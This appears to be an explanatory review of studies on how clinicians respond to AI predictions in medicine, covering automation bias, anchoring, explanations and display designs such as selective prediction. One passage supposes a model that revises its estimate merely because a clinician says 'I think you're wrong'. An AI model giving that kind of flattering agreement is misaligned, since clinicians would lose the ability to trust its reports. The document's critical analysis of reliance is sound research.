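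Three physicians reviewed answers to 315 cases, mostly from examinations and textbooks, without knowing which system had produced each answer. The systems were OpenAI's o3 with access to tools, o3 without tools, and the older GPT-4o. The physicians preferred the reasoning of o3 with tools in 84% of cases, most often because it cited literature or guidelines. They also ranked its final answer first in 49% of cases, compared with 32% for o3 without tools and 19% for GPT-4o.

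Even with tools, o3 was right in only 34.9% of these cases. Physicians ranked its answer first in 105 of the 110 cases where it was right, but also in 49 of the 205 where it was wrong (23.9%). When o3 had no tools, they ranked 27.4% of its wrong answers first. Yan and colleagues call this over-reliance.

That description is doubtful because physicians had to rank one of the three answers first in every case, even if they disliked all three. This rule also exaggerates how often they distrusted correct answers from o3 without tools, since such an answer could rank second merely because the version with tools was also correct and had a better explanation.

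In the study, physicians said which answer they would rather adopt. One criterion was whether an answer could change their mind if they disagreed with it, but the physicians never recorded their own judgements, so the study doesn't show whether any answer changed them. The result can help developers choose between displays, and it suggests that physicians can often recognise a good answer beside two others. At the bedside, however, a clinician usually has only one model's answer to compare with their own.

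A model can also cite a source and use it incorrectly. In 15 of the 50 cases where physicians rejected the reasoning of o3 with tools, the problem was that the model had found relevant evidence but misapplied it. A clinician who checked only that the source existed would have missed the error.

### Checking a reason and asking a question

A written rationale can name a finding, a value or a guideline, and a clinician can check each one separately. If it states that the sepsis patient's lactate is 3.0, the clinician can look at when the sample was taken and repeat the test. This helps only if people do check. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to a source. Clinicians have better reasons to check than someone doing an ordinary web search, but they may have less time.

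Source passages can help clinicians who read them. In *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (2025), a radiologist answered examination-style questions more accurately when given reference passages that a language model had retrieved. The improvement was substantial on one set of questions but not statistically significant on a second, smaller set. Because this result comes from one person reading background material, with no wrong prediction to resist, it shows only that the passages can be useful.

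A clinician can also reply to a language model. Kempt and Nagel argued for calling a second physician partly on the grounds that a diagnostic system's output stays the same whatever the physician argues. That isn't true of a system that can hold a conversation. If the sepsis patient had a seizure an hour ago, the clinician could tell the model and ask whether the seizure would change the estimate.

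How useful the reply is depends on whether the language model made the estimate itself. If it did, it can take the seizure into account and give a new estimate. If it is only justifying another model's 30%, its account of what difference the seizure would make is a guess unless it can rerun that model, and rerunning helps only if that model has an input for seizures.

A model's revised estimate is useful evidence only if the model responds to good arguments and not to bad ones. If the model would also have lowered its estimate because the clinician said "I think you're wrong", its agreement adds nothing to the clinician's own opinion. The clinician could test this by asking for the strongest evidence against their view, or by giving the new fact without revealing which answer they prefer.

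None of this could happen in the experiments with the physicians and radiologists, who read fixed text and could not reply. To test whether a conversation helps, researchers would need to have clinicians judge a case first, then question a model that is sometimes wrong, and measure both reliance rates.

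## Why do clinicians give up correct judgements for wrong predictions?

Measuring how often clinicians give up a correct judgement for a wrong prediction requires knowing what they thought before they saw the prediction. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) recorded these initial judgements for 28 pathology experts, just over half of whom had more than 15 years' experience.

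The experts looked at 20 images of tissue and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI system's estimate on the screen. Laboratories need this percentage because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour. One common test requires at least 25%, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value.

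The AI reduced the experts' average error from about 14.4 percentage points to 12.0, even though experts followed it to the wrong side of 25% slightly more often than to the right side. In 38 of the 560 AI-aided estimates (7%), an expert who had been right followed the AI to the wrong side. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong followed it to the right side.

The 7% is 38 of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start, so it understates the share of correct judgements that the experts gave up. Suppose the AI was on the wrong side of 25% for five images, giving 140 estimates, and the experts were first right in 100 of these. They would then have abandoned 38 of 100 correct judgements, a relative self-reliance of 62%. But some of the 38 changes might have happened anyway. An expert who judges by eye may say 24% one day and 27% two weeks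 later, and no comparison group repeated the task without AI.

### Anchoring on the number

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have seen, even an irrelevant one. Rosbach and colleagues modelled each final estimate as a weighted sum of the expert's first estimate (weight 0.55) and the AI's (0.44). An expert who first said 20% and then saw the AI's 40% would move to about 29%, crossing the 25% line.

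Moving halfway towards the advice is sensible if the adviser is as good as you are and has independent evidence, but it is a problem if people also do it when the advice is bad. When the AI's estimate was further from the truth than the experts' own, the weight they gave it fell to 0.30, so they discounted bad advice without ignoring it. Even this weight may overstate the AI's influence. Its estimates contained real information about the images, so experts taking a second look without AI would also have tended to move towards them.

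An explanation can give a clinician reason to discard a model's prediction, but the number may still influence the clinician's own estimate. Suppose the explanation helps the sepsis patient's clinician discover that the lactate sample was faulty. The combined risk is then about 8%, but a clinician who starts from the model's 30% and adjusts downwards may stop at 16% and treat. The clinicians who saw the misplaced heat maps in Jabbour and colleagues' study faced the same difficulty.

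An explanation can also strengthen the anchor by giving the clinician reasons for the number before they have thought of any against it. In an interview for Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu said that physicians in the dermatology experiment deferred especially strongly when a language model's explanation came first. That fits the idea, though the difference was not statistically significant.

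A risk estimate can change a patient's management without changing the diagnosis. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation from October 2026, radiology residents read breast images alongside wrong risk estimates and assigned each image a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the right category, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate, which a study that scored only the diagnosis would have missed.

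### The effort of checking

Checking a prediction takes work, and a clinician who expects the prediction to be right has little incentive to check it. Eye-tracking can show whether people look less carefully when they have AI. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a July 2026 study in which ten readers examined 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The AI marked suspicious areas and gave each a score.

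For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the typical reader's detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. With AI, the readers' eyes also settled on fewer points (0.44 per second, compared with 0.47) and stayed on each for slightly less time (0.54 seconds, compared with 0.56). These changes seem too small to explain the drop in detection. The readers may have looked at many of the cancers but judged them harmless because the AI had not marked them.

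The readers handled the AI's false alarms much better. For the 14 healthy women whose mammograms the AI marked, they correctly gave the all-clear 39% of the time with AI, up from 21% without it. A low score beside a mark may have reassured them. On one normal mammogram, the AI's marks had scores of 35% and 10%, and the number of readers who wrongly wanted to recall the woman fell from six to two.

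Looking less carefully at some areas can help. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists with AI spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and detected cancer more accurately. This viewing pattern is harmful if the cancer is in an area the AI did not mark.

An explanation that shows the clinician where to look makes checking easier, but it may also make the clinician feel that somebody has already done the checking. It also takes time to read. In the eye-tracking study, cases with four or more marks took 34 seconds, compared with 25 seconds for cases with none.

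### Time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues gave their experts a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The experts abandoned correct judgements equally often with and without it, in 19 of 280 estimates per condition. When they did so, their final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. With only 19 cases per condition, this difference could easily be due to chance, and a moderate change in how often experts abandoned correct judgements could have gone unnoticed.

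There is better evidence that hurried experts relied more on the AI. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely, their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54. This may have been reasonable, because the AI's estimate deserves more weight if hurrying makes an expert's own estimate worse and leaves the AI's unchanged. The countdown increased the average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points without AI, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 with it.

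Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a countdown is also an imperfect imitation of the pressure in a busy laboratory, which comes from the number of specimens waiting.

Explanations are probably least useful to people in a hurry. The pathology system showed which cells it had detected, along with example images, and Rosbach and colleagues think these may have increased trust. An expert with time can check whether the marked cells really are tumour cells, but one with only ten seconds could see the markings and think the system was thorough without checking any of them. Since everyone who saw the AI's estimate also saw the explanations, the experiment can't show whether the explanations increased trust.

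### Trust in a system that is usually right

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) is the best-known demonstration of automation bias in radiology. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms and gave them suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists good reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

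| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gaps are very large, but they don't measure how many correct judgements the radiologists gave up. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how often the radiologists would have chosen the right category without one. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder than the others, part of each gap would have existed without AI.

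Trusting a system with a good record is reasonable, except for kinds of patients it handles badly. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes a simulated AI built to have this weakness. It classified 50 of 60 tissue samples correctly but misclassified all ten samples with one mix of dark and light cells, so its overall accuracy of 83% would not show how it performed on those ten.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians notice such errors once they see what happens to their patients, in two experiments with a total of 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

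The labels were meaningless because the drug had the same effectiveness in both groups. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
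| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, physicians made the AI's labels look correct by following them. Because they gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, about 65% of those patients recovered, compared with about 48% of the others. A physician who compared only the overall recovery rates of the two groups would have concluded that the AI was correct. To see the error, they had to compare the groups separately for treated and untreated patients.

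That can't explain the second experiment, where 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug. The physicians still rated the useless drug as fairly effective, and as more effective in the group the AI had favoured. In both experiments, their rating for the "highly sensitive" group was close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many may have reported this percentage without subtracting the recovery rate among untreated patients.

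Vinas and colleagues accept that the physicians may have been deferring sensibly, because the physicians knew nothing about the disease and had no reason to think that the AI was untested. This is a fair defence of the early treatment decisions but a weaker defence of the final ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes. The physicians' trust in this AI and their attitudes to AI in general did not predict whom they treated in the first experiment. No group received labels from a human source, so the results may be due as much to the labels themselves as to their coming from an AI.

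The physicians saw no explanations for the labels. An explanation that revealed a weak basis for them, such as a measurement with no known connection to the drug, might have prompted the physicians to examine the outcomes more closely. A plausible explanation could have discouraged them from doing so. If the screen had shown that "less sensitive" patients break the drug down too quickly, a physician would have had a reason for every such patient who failed to recover.

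In everyday practice, it is hard to tell why clinicians come to agree with a model more often. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists who used AI in their routine work to look for blood clots in the lung. Their disagreement with the AI fell sharply at first and then levelled off. They may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have stopped questioning it.

### Low confidence and inexperience

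A clinician who is unsure has more reason to change their mind. In the pathology experiment, experts relied slightly less on the AI when they had been more confident in their first estimate. Reliance fell by 0.03 for each additional point on a five-point confidence scale.

Confidence after seeing the AI had the opposite association, with reliance rising by 0.08 for each point of confidence. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that feeling reassured leads people to rely on the system more. It is at least as likely that people felt reassured because they had agreed with it.

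An explanation helps an unsure clinician if it shows them something about the patient, but is harmful if it only reassures them about the answer. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a study from June 2026, asked radiology residents why they had revised their readings. When they changed the category, they said about equally often that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, they mainly cited trust in the AI.

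Experience seems to give some protection. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still did far worse than when it was right. In the pathology experiment, reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale of experience.

A 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found a sharper contrast. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery, on brain scans. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature. Inexperienced readers rated those scans as unremarkable 63% of the time without AI and 23% with it. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers.

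However, the ten readers in *Automation bias in action*, a meeting abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, had a median of 14 years' experience. The abstract appears to describe the same eye-tracking study as AuntMinnie's article, in which the detection rate fell by 32 points when the AI missed a cancer. Experience may therefore protect people from false alarms more than from misses. An expert can recognise a marked artery as a normal variant, but if the AI marks nothing, the expert has no particular spot to check. Dratsch and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the advantage they report for experienced readers was in resisting AI suggestions that were too high. But the eye-tracking study had no group of beginners, who might have missed even more.

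### Giving too little weight to a good prediction

Rosbach and colleagues remark that their pathologists, who sometimes gave up correct judgements, also seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the AI was right. The most thorough study of the opposite error, resisting good advice, is *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026).

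Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without an AI model's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The model saw only the X-ray. For each finding, the radiologists gave a probability and recommended whether to follow it up. The researchers compared these answers with the average opinion of five chest specialists, because many of these findings have no definitive test.

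The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and they knew that it performed well. When they saw its predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to them, but on average did not become more accurate. The predictions helped when the radiologist was unsure or the model was confident that a finding was absent. They hurt when the radiologist was confident that nothing was there or the model was uncertain.

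Agarwal and colleagues traced this pattern to two mistakes. First, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. The model that best describes their behaviour is, in log-odds,

final estimate = 0.88 × own estimate + 0.26 × evidence from the AI

where both weights would be 1 for someone who combined independent evidence correctly. For the sepsis patient, the clinician's 5% is a log-odds of −2.94, and the AI's evidence is the 1.35 by which its estimate exceeds the ward average. With full weights, the total is −1.59, which gives the familiar 17%. With the radiologists' weights, it is −2.24, or about 10%. A clinician who behaved like them would not treat.

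Underweighting good evidence could never, on its own, make a decision worse. The person's judgement shifts in the right direction but not far enough, so if they do change their decision, someone who weighed the evidence fully would have changed it too.

The radiologists' second mistake, which can make decisions worse, was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. If the evidence that the clinician and the sepsis model share would by itself put the risk at 40%, the model's 30% is reassuring, and the clinician should lower their estimate from 5% to about 3%. A clinician who overlooks the overlap compares the 30% with the ward average of 10% and raises their estimate instead.

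The radiologists did something similar. When the model gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their own estimates on average, though correctly combining the model's probability with their own judgement would have lowered them. So people who give an AI too little weight overall can still abandon correct judgements because of it.

The two mistakes can also offset each other. If the shared evidence puts the sepsis risk at 20%, the correct combined risk is 8%. A clinician who ignores the overlap but gives the model full weight arrives at 17% and treats unnecessarily. One who also underweights the model arrives at 10% and correctly waits. Persuading clinicians to trust a model more could therefore make their decisions worse if they still don't allow for the evidence they share with it.

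An explanation could help with this by showing which evidence the model used, unless the radiologist takes a familiar finding as confirmation and counts it twice. Explanations can also increase the weight people give to good advice, as the annotated brain scans in Gaube and colleagues' study seem to have done. Agarwal and colleagues did not test explanations, so it is unknown whether explanations would have corrected either mistake.

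Results varied widely among the radiologists, and 48% of them improved with AI. According to Agarwal and colleagues, experience and unaided accuracy do not reliably predict who benefits. They cite a later analysis, apparently *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), which found larger gains among people who judged their own accuracy more realistically.

### Why warnings can backfire

In an editorial quoted by AuntMinnie, the radiologist Paola Clauser calls for more awareness of automation bias and a critical approach to AI in daily work. Clinicians who are warned about the bias may reject more wrong predictions if the warning leads them to check more carefully, but if it only makes them suspicious, they will reject more of the right ones too.

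In 60 disagreements with a model, the imaginary clinicians switched to 30 of its right predictions and 8 of its wrong ones, and finished with 42 correct decisions. If a warning halved their willingness to switch, whether the model was right or wrong, they would follow only 4 wrong predictions, and automation bias would appear to have halved. But they would also follow only 15 right predictions, and their correct decisions would fall to 31.

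Some clinicians are already suspicious of AI. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study of mammography, a senior radiologist pointed out that many colleagues had had bad experiences with older computer-aided detection systems. A warning could deepen their distrust of a newer system that doesn't deserve it.

Physicians with general training in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult ChatGPT about six fictitious patients. Those whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose version had none. All of them had taken the course, so the trial does not show whether it helped. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews this kind of evidence and concludes that it does not establish the size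 or duration of the harm from relying on AI.

### Which error costs more

Counting errors also gives them equal weight, though they are rarely equally serious. In the sepsis example, treatment is worthwhile when the probability of sepsis is above 15%, which implies that failing to treat a patient with sepsis is about 5.7 times as bad as treating one without it. Overreliance and underreliance can each lead to either error, depending on what the model predicted.

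| Model's prediction | Following it when it is wrong | Rejecting it when it is right |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Unnecessary treatment (cost 1) | Untreated sepsis (cost 5.7) |
| Low risk | Untreated sepsis (cost 5.7) | Unnecessary treatment (cost 1) |

Underreliance is the more dangerous error when the model's estimate is higher than the clinician's, as it is for this patient, and overreliance is more dangerous when the model's estimate is lower. The two errors would be equally bad if treatment were worthwhile only above 50%.

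Rosbach and colleagues consider it generally more serious to follow an estimate of tumour content that is too high than one that is too low. If the AI persuades a pathologist that a sample contains enough tumour when it does not, the genetic test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. A warning to be sceptical of high estimates would therefore make sense in the pathology laboratory, but the same warning on the sepsis ward could leave more patients untreated.

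## Which ways of presenting a prediction help when it conflicts with the clinician's view?

Instead of warning clinicians about automation bias, designers can change what they see and when, for example by hiding the prediction until the clinician has recorded a view, or by hiding it altogether when it is probably wrong. The best design would help clinicians follow more right predictions without following more wrong ones. But a design can also raise average accuracy without helping clinicians tell which predictions are right, by leading them to favour either the model's predictions or their own views, whichever are usually right.

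### Recording a judgement first

The simplest change is to hide the prediction until the clinician has recorded their own estimate. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing step because it makes people think about a case when they might otherwise just accept an answer. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested several such steps on members of the public, including deciding first, waiting for the advice and having to ask for it. Mishra and colleagues summarise the result as less overreliance but more effort. Less overreliance does not by itself mean that people got better at telling good advice from bad, since someone who ignored all advice would have no overreliance.

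Recording the clinician's estimate before showing the model's prevents the model's estimate from being counted twice. The clinician who puts the sepsis patient's risk at 5% can combine that figure with the model's 30% to get 17%, if the evidence is independent. If the clinician instead sees the 30% first and then settles on 12% as their own view, combining 12% with 30% gives 34%, because the 12% already reflects the model's estimate. The hospital also needs the clinician's first estimate to measure the two reliance rates.

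There is less evidence that judging first improves the final decision. In Xu and colleagues' dermatology experiment, people who judged first ended up about as accurate as people who saw the AI's answer first. A clinician who has recorded an estimate may also feel bound to defend it. The radiologists Agarwal and colleagues studied already gave an AI's predictions too little weight, and becoming more attached to their first reading could make that worse.

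The extra time needed depends on the task. Typing a percentage takes seconds if the clinician has already examined the patient. A radiologist who must read a scan unaided and then again with the AI's marks could spend nearly twice as long on it.

Some clinicians question a model's prediction without being required to. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) gave 16 clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics a dashboard showing how a patient's risk had changed over time, which measurements mattered most to it, and a written recommendation. Clinicians could click on a measurement to see its history. Senior clinicians explored the data more and took slightly longer, while junior ones clicked less and used the dashboard mainly to organise their analysis. The clinicians felt more confident and found the work less demanding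 with the dashboard, but they were no more accurate. Optional checks may mostly reach clinicians who would have checked anyway, which is an argument for making a few compulsory.

### Arguing for more than one answer

Even a clinician who judges the case before seeing the model's prediction usually sees reasons only for that prediction. Tim Miller, a computer scientist, has proposed an alternative called evaluative AI, which gives no recommendation. The clinician considers several possible diagnoses, and the system supplies the evidence for and against each.

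For the sepsis patient, such a system would list the raised lactate, the fast heart rate and the blood culture order as evidence for sepsis, and the patient's age as evidence against it. The clinician could see at once which items they had already considered. But they would not have the 30% estimate to combine with their own, and a list of three items for sepsis and one against is a poor substitute for it.

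*Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, by Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, describes a version that still makes recommendations but gives two, so that the clinician has to decide between them like a judge. Either a single system argues for each of two diagnoses, or two systems each argue for a different one. Fregosi and colleagues planned to compare both forms with an ordinary system that gives one diagnosis and an explanation, using ten cases adapted from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They wanted to measure accuracy, confidence and whether clinicians still felt that the decisions were their own.

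Fregosi and colleagues were still collecting data when they described the experiment in 2025. The results will be hard to interpret because every participant works through five cases with the ordinary system and then five different cases with a judicial one. Any change could come from practice, a problem the researchers acknowledge, or from the cases themselves.

Presenting two diagnoses equally also hides how much more likely one of them is. Suppose a model's first diagnosis is right in 80% of cases and its second in another 15%. A clinician who always accepts the first is right 80% of the time, but one who finds both arguments equally persuasive and picks at random is right only 47.5%. To do better than always accepting the first, a clinician must choose correctly in more than 84% of the cases where one of the two is right. A well-informed specialist might manage this, but a tired junior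 doctor reading two fluent arguments might not. Showing each diagnosis's probability beside the argument for it would reduce this risk.

Some evidence suggests that showing people opposing arguments makes them rely less on a model without helping them judge when it is right. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which a second opinion that disagreed with an AI lowered people's reliance on the AI, whether or not the AI was right. Reading two arguments also takes longer than reading one, and clinicians would have to do it even for patients whose diagnosis is not in doubt.

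### Comparing the patient's image with labelled examples

Pictures may be quicker to compare than arguments. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) tested a display that puts four other X-rays beside the patient's. If the AI diagnoses a collapsed lung, the four are X-rays in which other physicians have confirmed a collapsed lung, and the physician decides whether the patient's looks like them.

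This display selects images by diagnosis alone, unlike an ordinary retrieval system, so it doesn't show how the AI reached its answer. It is meant to help the physician check the answer, which is what Fok and Weld think a useful explanation should do.

Sixty-nine physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays from a list of 14 options. They saw three with no AI, three with the AI's diagnosis alone, three with a heat map available and three with the labelled examples. The AI diagnosed two-thirds of the images correctly, and the last column of this table weights the other two columns accordingly.

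| Display | Accuracy when AI right | Accuracy when AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% | 38% |
| Diagnosis only | 64% | 27% | 52% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% | 52% |
| Diagnosis and labelled examples | 69% | 27% | 55% |

Solomon and colleagues describe the examples as giving the highest overall accuracy, 70%, but that figure covers only the images the AI got right. On those images, accuracy was five points higher with the examples than with the diagnosis alone, and there was no advantage on the images it got wrong. The five-point difference could easily be chance, since the 95% interval around each figure is about 12 points either way.

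The experiment also had little power to show whether the examples help physicians notice the AI's errors. Without AI, physicians were right about only 24% of the images that the AI got wrong, so they had few correct judgements to give up. The dermatology experiment had the same problem.

The display shows examples only of the AI's diagnosis. This is a weakness, because a patient's X-ray may look a lot like those examples and even more like examples of another condition. An easy fix would be to show four images of each diagnosis when the physician has already recorded one that differs from the AI's. The physician would have eight extra images to look at, but only in those cases.

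### Reporting how the model does on similar cases

A clinician who can't check a prediction directly can still ask how often the model is right about patients like this one. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of providing that information. They recruited 272 American adults through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Participants judged from census data whether individual Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. They did ten practice cases, then 40 that counted towards a bonus, and learned after each case whether they had been right.

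Most participants also saw predictions from a random forest that was right in 80% of the cases. Some saw only the prediction, and others saw one more piece of information with it. Behzad and colleagues calculated the forest's accuracy on similar cases by training a decision tree to sort people into groups according to where the forest tended to make mistakes. The screen showed the forest's accuracy for the person's group, for example 82.5%, next to its overall accuracy.

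For half of the wrong predictions, the model's confidence and its accuracy on similar cases were both below 80%, correctly signalling that the prediction might be wrong. Behzad and colleagues chose the other half so that both figures were above 80% and therefore misleading. The table shows the odds that people followed the model, relative to people who saw only its prediction.

| Display | Correct decisions | Model right | Model wrong, fair warning | Model wrong, misleading signal |
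|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | | | |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| With overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| With confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| With accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Both kinds of case-by-case information helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones. People followed right predictions much more often than before, and overall they followed wrong predictions no more often. Telling them that the model was right 80% of the time had no such effect, because that figure is the same for every case and so can't help anyone decide which predictions to reject.

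However, when the model was wrong but the number beside its prediction was high, people were considerably more likely to follow the prediction than if they had seen no number.

In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026), most of whom had run the original experiment, recommend applying these results to physicians. They report that showing accuracy on similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident, but the data do not support this. In those cases, people who saw the model's accuracy on similar cases followed the model more often than people who saw only its prediction. They followed it slightly less often than people who saw its confidence, but that difference could be chance. Their 1.9-point advantage in correct decisions over people who saw the overall accuracy could also be chance. The plain confidence score, which is easier to produce,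 did at least as well.

The idea still suits medicine, because a hospital can compare past estimates with outcomes. Suppose that of 200 earlier patients who resembled the sepsis patient and had an estimate near 30%, only 24 developed sepsis. The model's evidence for this patient should then count as 12% rather than 30%. Combined with the clinician's 5%, it gives about 6%, and the clinician should wait. Clinicians can read the extra number quickly, but it is reliable only if the hospital has had enough similar patients. Clinicians would also lack the immediate feedback that may have taught Behzad's participants how far to trust such a number.

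### Showing what each data source suggests

Many newer models combine several kinds of data, such as an X-ray and laboratory results. If the predictions based on each kind disagree, that might warn the clinician without requiring past records. Mishra and colleagues tested this in their used-car experiment, which showed people separate predictions based on photographs and specifications. A breakdown by type of case shows where these separate predictions made people follow the advice more.

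The two verdicts agreed for half the cars and conflicted for the other half. Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time in both halves, so agreement was not evidence that the advice was right.

| | Overall verdict only | With separate verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts agree: followed right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Verdicts agree: overrode wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
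| Verdicts conflict: followed right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Verdicts conflict: overrode wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

People treated matching verdicts as confirmation and ignored conflicting ones. All the verdicts came from the same language model, so agreement between two of them was much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent appraisers would have been. People may have ignored the conflicts because nothing on the screen explained what a conflict meant. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict and stating how reliable the advice is in those cases. Showing only conflicts would remove the false reassurance, but nobody has yet tested whether these changes would help people catch errors.

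These participants could see all the photographs and specifications themselves. A clinician might instead use separate verdicts to work out how far the model's evidence overlaps with their own. Suppose the screen showed that the sepsis patient's risk was 30% based on the laboratory results alone, and 10%, the ward average, based on everything else. A clinician who had already allowed for the laboratory results would know that the model's prediction added no new evidence, and could keep their own estimate of 5%. This would help with the hardest part of the odds calculation, but the clinician would have to read two or three numbers instead of one.

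### Hiding predictions that are probably wrong

If extra information makes wrong predictions more persuasive, showing less may be safer. In selective prediction, the system replaces a prediction that is likely to do harm with an instruction to the clinician to decide alone. Developers have usually tested this in simulations, assuming that a clinician who gets no prediction will decide as they would have without AI.

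In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in nine American states. Most of the team had worked on the earlier experiment with heat maps from biased models, and the patients again had acute respiratory failure. For each patient, clinicians decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient could need any combination of these, or none.

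Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For three of those six, the model was wrong about at least one condition. A randomly chosen 125 clinicians saw all of the model's scores. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong scores, but could still see the scores for the other conditions. To imitate an imperfect system, the researchers also hid a few correct scores, about 11% of all those hidden. Before starting, the 134 clinicians had to confirm that when the model deferred it "may or may not believe the patient has the condition".

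The next table covers only the decisions where the model's score was one that the system would withhold.

| | No AI | Score shown | Model defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Condition present but not treated | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Condition absent but treated | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong scores led clinicians to give more unnecessary treatment and to miss more treatment that patients needed. Deferral, which hid those scores, eliminated the increase in unnecessary treatment. It still led to more undertreatment than having no AI, though no more than showing the wrong scores did. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreating these patients may do more harm than overtreating them.

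Deferral appears to have helped clinicians tell who needed treatment, as well as making them more cautious about treating. On their own, clinicians treated 69% of the conditions that were present and 40% of those that were absent, a gap of 29 percentage points. When they saw the wrong scores, the gap shrank to 4 points, so they barely distinguished the two. When the model deferred, the gap was 17 points, so hiding the scores restored about half of the clinicians' lost ability to tell who needed treatment.

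Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the model had found nothing, even though they had confirmed that it didn't mean this. Or the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily, making clinicians less likely to think of the others. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice, but by only 2 points among the 78 who had. This suggests that experience with these tools helps, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to compare the groups reliably.

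The main result also calls for caution. The patients without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain some of the later errors. The researchers compared each AI group with the no-AI baseline but not with each other, so the five-point advantage of hiding the scores is uncertain. After collecting the data, they also found a fault in how the survey selected cases.

Real systems can't identify which of their predictions are wrong, so most would have to defer to the clinician by withholding uncertain predictions. Agarwal and colleagues found that uncertain predictions made radiologists' decisions worse, which gives this approach some support. But a sepsis model that hid every estimate between 20% and 60% would hide this patient's 30%, and the clinician would keep their own estimate of 5% and wait. On this ward, deferral would also mean that the model's estimate was at least twice the average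 risk, so a clinician would be mistaken to take it as a sign that nothing was wrong.

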